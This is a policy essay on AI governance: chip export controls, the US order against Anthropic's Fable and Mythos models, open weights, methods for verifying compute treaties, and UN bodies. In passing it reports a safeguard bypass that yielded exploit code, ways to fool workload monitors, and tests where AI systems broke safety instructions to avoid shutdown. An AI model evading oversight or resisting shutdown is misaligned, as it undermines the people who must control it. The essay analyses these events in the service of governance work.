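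### Chips and rented computing power

An export control forbids companies to send a listed product to certain buyers or for certain uses without a government licence. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China, and has widened them several times. But a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) described its November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from using such remote access to get round the existing limits.

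The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this figure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits each operation handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, a little over a third of the 2,048 closely related chips that DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

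Linked data centres count as one. A customer could still rent chips from several unconnected operators. That would work for running many copies of a finished model, but it would be a poor way to train a large one, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt.

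*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Department of Justice case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or seven times the new threshold. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed at the time (Stan, *White House*, 2026). But in December he told a Senate hearing that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026).

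It is harder to establish whether the controls work, and people on both sides can cite Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence. Yu (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that K3 came close to the leading American systems although Moonshot had much less computing power. That looks like a failure of the controls. But if Kratsios is right that Moonshot used banned chips and distilled Anthropic's Fable model, the company relied on evasion to keep up, and better enforcement might have held it back.

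Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if the controls cut off all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, and it describes a delay rather than a halt. A delay can still be valuable because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, and each extra month gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too.

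### The order against Fable and Mythos

Companies also limit access to their own models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, who could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, on 12 June, the US Department of Commerce imposed a much stricter limit, using export law to require a licence for these two models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly not authorised compulsory licensing of models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department's letter barred all foreign nationals from access, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could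 not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the task as routine defensive work and reported that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

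The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

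The legal argument turned on what counts as an export. The weights never left Anthropic's servers, and users abroad received only answers. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, since export law covers "technology" in the form of information and some answers might help people build controlled cyber tools. That would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking all use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself "release" it. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology through access, but the rules don't treat ordinary software as released just because a skilled user could work out its source code.

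The episode doesn't fully support the argument by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. A model on its developer's servers has a very effective chokepoint, which Anthropic closed in an evening, although the company could not separate permitted users from forbidden ones. Developers lose that chokepoint once somebody has stolen or released the weights.

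In November BIS formally removed the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. As Rozenshtein had pointed out, export law fits weights better than it fits a model's answers or access to the model. A future order like the one in June would therefore have to rely on the same disputed arguments, and foreign customers can hardly predict when one might come.

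### Should anyone be allowed to publish the weights?

The first argument against open release is that it can't be undone. When Anthropic learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, it could withdraw the model, improve the filter and put it back. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one and strip out its safeguards. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that removing safeguards takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

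Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts these dangers but thinks restriction is aimed at the wrong problem. He describes 2024 experiments in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples and less than $0.20, using the service that lets customers adapt models. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe. But OpenAI can inspect what customers upload, suspend their accounts or end the service, while nobody has such control over a copy on a private computer.

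Gomes's argument about power is more persuasive. In a 2024 survey that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with the type of chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. Most countries cannot train a frontier model. They can download a smaller model, adapt it to their own languages and laws and run it on ordinary servers, or they can send their data to a foreign company and depend on it to keep serving them. That service can stop quickly, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

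Open weights also make it easier for outsiders to examine a model. CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without asking DeepSeek, whereas METR needed Anthropic's consent. If only a few companies and their governments can examine the most capable models, everyone else has to rely on what they report about those models.

Gomes also argues that restriction drives people to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody monitors them. The smuggling case partly supports this, but it doesn't show that total risk is higher than it would be without controls. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools. This is weaker evidence, because an employee who uses an unapproved chatbot to write a report has little in common with a group trying to make a pathogen.

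Gomes would keep weights open and build safeguards into chips so that others could verify what the chips were running. These safeguards would not cover chips already in use, or small models that run on ordinary computers. Delaying the release of weights looks like the better compromise for the most dangerous abilities. A developer could first give a model to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, retrain a copy to see what an attacker could do with it, and publish the weights only when weaker or older models already offer much the same help. This would leave poorer countries some months behind but would not shut them out permanently.

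### Is denial by a few states global governance?

A major practical advantage of denial is that it doesn't need everyone's agreement. The United States and its partners, some of which cooperate in a supply-chain group called Pax Silica, control enough of the chip industry to slow other countries' developers without negotiating with them. If those developers would have been careless or released dangerous weights, the delay benefits people everywhere, including in countries that had no say.

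Excluded states can object that nobody consulted them. Under the November rule, a Brazilian company needs a licence for chips that an American-owned company in the same city can buy without one. The rule restricts the Brazilian company because of what somebody else might do with the chips, and the company has no international body to appeal to. China's complaint about a monopoly over computing power is self-interested, but Gomes makes a similar point on behalf of countries that have no frontier developers to protect. Denying access can also speed up a race, as Su and Jia feared an NPT for AI would, and it gives excluded states little reason to share information about accidents with the states restricting them.

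These controls also place no obligations on the countries that impose them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American chips in an American company's test, and no export rule would have stopped them. Limiting access can reduce the number of developers whose mistakes could harm everyone, but it doesn't make the remaining developers more careful.

Nuclear controls also began by denying access, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty then promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The nuclear powers have kept their disarmament promise badly, but the treaty still gave other states a reason to join and a text to cite when they complain. An equivalent for AI might offer computing time, or early use of the best models for defence, to countries that accept chip licences and guard what they receive.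 Anthropic said in June that it hoped to extend Mythos to more international partners, but it was coordinating with the US government over who they would be.

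## Could states check that others keep an agreement on AI?

A bargain that offered computing time in return for accepting controls would work only if each side could check what the other did. With the methods available in December 2026, states could probably find most very large data centres and, if the owners let inspectors in, count the chips inside. They could not yet reliably tell what those chips were computing without access to information that companies and governments keep secret.

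### What a verifier would have to observe

An agreement might ban training runs above a set amount of compute, oblige states to declare their large data centres, or require models to pass agreed tests before release. Each rule calls for different evidence. To check a training limit, a verifier needs to know how many operations each run used. To check declarations, it has to search for undeclared data centres. To check a testing rule, it must confirm that the model in service is the one that passed, because a developer could test one set of weights and release another.

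*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, which could take place in a hidden data centre or in spare hours at a known one. The paper also points out that proof of compliance is only as useful as the rule. For example, a verifier may establish that a training run stayed under a computing limit without showing that the resulting model is safe.

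Proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight. The four that give figures would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The strictest is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), which would also monitor chip clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

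### Large runs need large sites

Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each chip performs 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. Together, 100,000 chips perform 4×10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and reach the limit in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run takes about eight years, and the model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

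A developer needs about 7,900 chips to reach the limit within a year. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, including surrounding equipment, the chips would draw about 8 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. Most proposals for verification therefore start with hardware.

### Chip registers and supply-chain records

A register would record every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. It could begin with very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

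Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the 29-day run needs. These chips pose little danger if they are scattered among thousands of small owners, but a register would not show whether somebody had gathered them in one place.

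Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate export document checks as having low effectiveness because smugglers can forge shipping papers or buy through shell companies. They suggest that officials also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If a buyer had diverted 5% of a large shipment, a request for 60 chips would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The burden would be small, since data centres already replace about nine of every 2,000 such chips a year because of faults.

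The owner might send a convincing replica chip, so the embassy would need staff who could recognise one. Avellar and Grunewald designed the scheme to enforce American export rules. China would be very unlikely to send its chips to an American embassy, so a treaty would need a collection point that both sides trusted.

### Satellites and electricity

A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and must remove the same amount of heat. It may cover only 2,000 square metres and still need rows of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with rows of them stands out in satellite images. A data centre with a tenth of the computing power can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

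Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier built by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. In the worked example, a site with 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the sites that satellites miss are mostly too small to matter for that limit.

This conclusion rests on one public analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. A state that disguised its cooling equipment or put the chips inside an existing factory might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide. But intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than outside researchers can.

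Electricity records help narrow the search, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for a verifier to look into each one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is far too many to investigate closely.

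### On-site inspection

Inspectors inside a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register and check that the machines work. They can find missing or extra chips, but they can't tell what a rack of servers is computing by looking at it.

An owner might deceive inspectors by showing them fake machines. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on and verify who is showing them round.

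Inspection by live video costs less, but software can now generate a false video feed in real time. Inspectors can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Timing also matters. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, lists "periodic" audits among the measures the government could require for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer admits to having no legal experience, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

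### Devices in and around the chips

Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that can prove their identity and help a verifier estimate where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

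An owner can delay the replies to obscure a chip's position. If the verifier's estimates assume ordinary internet routes, a fast private line can make the chip seem closer than it is. The method also cannot locate a chip that is still in a crate. But it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A basic version already exists for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one for its newer Blackwell chips.

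The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster had no written confirmation of this, and Nvidia did not comment.

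A state that knows where a chip is still cannot tell what it is being used for. A meter on the chip could count operations. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the count. Stronger designs seal the chip in a case with a guard processor, or build thousands of small circuits into the chip that stop it working without a valid licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including such meters, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

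Sensors outside the chip could be ready sooner because they work with existing hardware. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of processor most AI developers use. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (answering requests or standing idle) and set it to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

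This is encouraging because earlier methods for recognising training had mostly been tested on cooperative users. The classifiers Ansari describes were 95% accurate in such conditions, but nobody had systematically tested them against evasion. However, Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip at a site with 100,000 chips had a monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need to combine signals from many chips before acting. A more serious weakness is that if the owner secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording what permitted work looks like, the monitor can learn to accept training and may never raise an alarm.

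Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips or in and out of a cluster, could provide more detail, but a state will not trust a recording device built by its rival. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would produce raw evidence of what went in and out, but a verifier would still have to work out whether the computing broke a rule.

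### Cryptographic records of training

A developer can also keep a record of training that others can check later. It saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and gives the verifier a *hash* of each copy, a short fingerprint that reveals practically nothing about the weights but would change if anyone altered them. After training, the verifier picks parts of the run at random, and a trusted cluster repeats them with the declared code and data. The results should match the saved copies, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

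If the developer has falsified 1% of the stretches, a verifier that repeats 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false. When the run is divided into 1,000 stretches, repeating 300 takes 30% of the original computing, or 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations for a run at the limit. Dividing it into 100,000 stretches cuts that to 0.3%, but the developer then has to store 100,000 copies of the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, that is 100,000 terabytes.

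The record covers only what the developer declared. To find undeclared runs, the verifier must account for all the chips' time, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared work explains only 68 million, the verifier needs to know what the chips did for the other 4 million, which is enough for almost 6×10<sup>24</sup> operations.

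Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that the hardware firm is building to repeat computations and tap the network on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. These are the developers' own accounts, and one rack has far fewer chips than a site with 100,000.

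### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal what instruments do not detect, such as a hidden site or an order to falsify records. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three layers of verification, alongside chip features, network taps and sensors. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, and states have used both before.

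The value of whistleblowers and interviews depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government that threatens its engineers' families could make both figures much lower. Fewer people may also need to know as AI agents take over more of the work. Interviewers can look for inconsistencies between accounts, but a well-rehearsed group may not give them any.

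### How quickly a limit wears out

If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 1.1×10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 1.2×10<sup>24</sup> in four. The table shows how long training would take at each date with the same chips.

| Number of chips | Today (10<sup>26</sup>) | In two years (1.1×10<sup>25</sup>) | In four years (1.2×10<sup>24</sup>) |
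|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 321 days | 36 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 9 years | 357 days |

After two years, a site at the edge of what satellites can reliably detect could finish the run in about a month. After four, a site with 1,000 chips could do the same, and it might look like a hospital from outside. These estimates assume that the amount of computation needed falls to a third each year. If it halved each year instead, it would fall to 2.5×10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and the same problem would arrive later. Faster chips would make it arrive sooner.

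In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. When a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than its predecessors, the panel would lower the limit to match. This would keep the rule relevant but make it harder to enforce, because each reduction would cover smaller sites and more owners with legitimate business. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that efforts to find hidden capacity will fail before the other parts of verification do. A register and monitors on known chips can keep working at lower limits, though they will cost more.

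The slow development of hardware makes this worse. If meters on chips take five and a half to eight years to become widespread and the threefold rate holds, the computing needed will have fallen at least 400-fold by then. A hundred of today's chips could then finish the run in about ten weeks.

States could try to slow the decline by restricting research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help to check compliance with such restrictions, including ways to look for covert projects. But a small team can test an idea on far fewer chips than it takes to train a frontier model, so research would probably be harder to monitor than training. Restricting research would also intrude much further into ordinary science.

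### Computing that a training limit misses

A limit on training doesn't cover the computing used to run a finished model, known as *inference*. With more inference, a model can become more capable without extra training, because it can try a task many times or work longer on each attempt. An owner with many chips can also run thousands of agents at once. An agreement that limited only training might leave most of this activity unregulated.

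Inference and training also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state in control of a data centre could blur the difference between the two. They see promise in limiting how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs usually need faster links than inference does. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes such limits. Where no check gives enough assurance, it requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

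A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. This would slow the run, because chips in different cities would exchange data over much slower connections than those inside a building. But even at half speed, 100 sites with 1,000 chips each would finish the run in the worked example in 58 days instead of 29, and satellites would probably miss all the sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that progress in distributed training may make it hard to exempt even data centres with a few hundred chips.

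### Would China and the United States agree?

The British research institute Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically unworkable for now. It argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. President Trump's rejection of international control in September 2026 fits that assessment.

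How serious the Chinese objection is depends on the method, as the table shows.

| Method | What the inspected side gives away | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and records | Who owns how many chips, and possibly who the customers are | Company records exist, but no global register |
| Satellites and electricity records | Little, though power use shows how busy a site is | Usable for large sites |
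| On-site inspection | The building's layout, equipment and security | Usable where the owner agrees |
| Location checks | Where each chip is | Prototype built; products in development |
| Meters built into chips | Potentially everything the chip does | Years away |
| Current sensors and network taps | Patterns of work; a tap could also expose data | Experiments and pilots |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Code, data and weights, unless a sealed cluster does the work | Pilots |
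| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Usable, but of uncertain value |

Several researchers are trying to reduce how much the inspected side has to reveal. Amodo wants to let a developer prove a specific claim, for example that certain chips are running only a model that has passed agreed tests, without revealing the weights, training data or customer data. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* to work on the same problem. Their approaches included *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

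Proving that chips are doing only inference is probably easier than proving that a training run kept to a limit. Inference-only checks would suit a complete pause on training, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into them. Checks on training limits would let some training continue, which might make an agreement easier for both governments to accept.

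A still less intrusive option is for companies to disclose only how they divide their computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a company that slows down cuts the share of computing it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%.

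Dean and Larsen admit that a determined cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips. If it could hide that many from the auditors and use them together, it could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 48 days. Disclosure with that margin could therefore show that a company had broadly slowed down, but could not enforce a strict limit on individual runs.

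These proposals answer part of the Chinese objection, because a verifier can learn something useful without holding the weights. But both sides would still have to trust the equipment. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and China has reason to fear that a meter inside one could also be used to spy on its owner or shut the chip down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions and having states jointly vet monitoring devices. They think the chip features, taps and sensors could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

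Chinese and foreign researchers are at least discussing verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues describe approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and recommend joint research that both sides can trust. They acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and their paper doesn't commit either government to anything.

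Better technology does less to answer the American objection, since a government that rejects limits doesn't need a way to verify them. It also doesn't settle what China would want in return. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to obtain a mutual one. Such pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also give China more reason to hide chips.

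Verification could still make an agreement less disruptive to business. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking their work aren't ready. With working tools, the same data centres could keep serving customers. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial benefit for the United States, which might not need to ban sales to whole countries if it could check how foreign buyers used American chips.

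Chatham House expects serious cooperation to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than coordinating. Governments would then have to use whatever methods already existed. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear history and urges experts to prepare the technical work even while a political opening seems unlikely. If a crisis came in 2027, states could send inspectors, study satellite images and switch off data centres, but the meters that might let them avoid a shutdown would still be years away.

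## What do the United Nations bodies do about AI security?

The United Nations (UN) studies the risks of AI, hosts talks about them and has agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons, but none of its bodies tests, licenses or inspects frontier developers. If states ever wanted to send inspectors into one another's data centres, the UN's decision-making rules would be an obstacle. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, and a majority can outvote the United States or China but can't bind either. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every member, but the United States and China are among the five permanent members that can veto them.

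### The Scientific Panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss it. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

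The Panel may inform policy but not recommend it. For example, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) could state that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, but could not recommend that states license the companies that build such systems.

The Panel also works from existing research and can't order a company to hand over evidence. In its report of 1 July, the Panel warned that agents might create new risks by interacting with one another. By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for weeks, but the company had not made that public.

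The Panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The other 191 UN members share the remaining 10%. Companies in the same two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess those models, and the Panel described the institutions that could do this for them as "embryonic".

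On agents, the Panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 per year. The Panel also reported laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Growth at that speed is difficult for the Panel to keep up with, since its first comprehensive report will not appear until 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. In the meantime, it publishes short thematic briefs. One brief described the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened, which is quick by UN standards.

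In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called the Panel "fully independent". Its members had full control over the report's content, and the UN expressly does not endorse the findings. The United States opposed the Panel from the start. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, which is an objection to the UN having such a panel at all and not evidence that anyone steers its members.

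Criticism has also come from the opposite direction. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's own approach to AI reinforces the concentration of power that the Panel warns about. This criticism concerns the UN more than the Panel's science, and the Panel has little chance to answer it because it is not allowed to recommend policy.

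### The Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, UN members promised to hold a regular dialogue on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

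Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, co-chaired the Dialogue. Tammsaar told IT-Online that the meeting should "spark AI's San Francisco moment". San Francisco is where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The Geneva meeting produced an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September.

The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the first two. One is that AI holds great promise for development if states weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The other is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Almost any government could accept both statements, and neither covers what a company should do before it runs an agent.

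Protecting children was another recurring theme. Countries can agree on this more easily than on frontier models, because several major powers see an advantage in having the most capable AI.

The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must lead talks in which governments try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The outcome will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs admitted that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

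The Panel has to present its findings at every Dialogue. At best, negotiators would then debate what to do rather than whether agents can break their instructions. But governments don't have to accept the findings, and a delegation that dislikes them can question the Panel's independence.

### Capacity or safety first?

In the consultations on the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

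Developing countries have several reasons for putting it first. Many had no part in making the existing rules. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* reports that 118 countries are outside the major discussions of AI governance. Their governments have reason to fear that others will write safety rules to suit countries that already have frontier models. African leaders warned of a wider danger, "digital colonialism", in the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI, according to SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025).

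The Panel found that most UN members rely on AI that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. If Kenya's health ministry wanted to know whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Kiswahili as reliably as in English, Kenya could take part in joint tests through the network of safety institutes, to which it belongs. A country without trained testers has to trust the developer, so building its capacity to test AI is a way to make it safer.

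The two priorities can still conflict. The official website of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists open AI models and high-performance computing for developing countries among the subjects for discussion. Spreading computing power to more countries creates more places where somebody could train or run a dangerous model, and American export controls aim to limit that spread.

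Capacity-building is also an easy subject for governments that don't want to discuss limits. Rich states can pay for training courses in poorer ones without restricting their own companies, and the poorer states don't have to give anything up in return. The ranking may only reflect what governments expect to get from the UN, so it doesn't show that they think the dangers are small.

Spending the money on testers and emergency response teams before spending it on data centres could serve both aims. A country that can repair flaws quickly is safer whatever happens abroad, and its neighbours are a little safer too.

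### The Security Council hears the developers

The Security Council deals with threats to international peace. It can impose sanctions, authorise force and create duties for all states. In 2004, it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. In principle, it could require similar laws on stolen model weights or AI help with pathogens. Such a resolution would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto.

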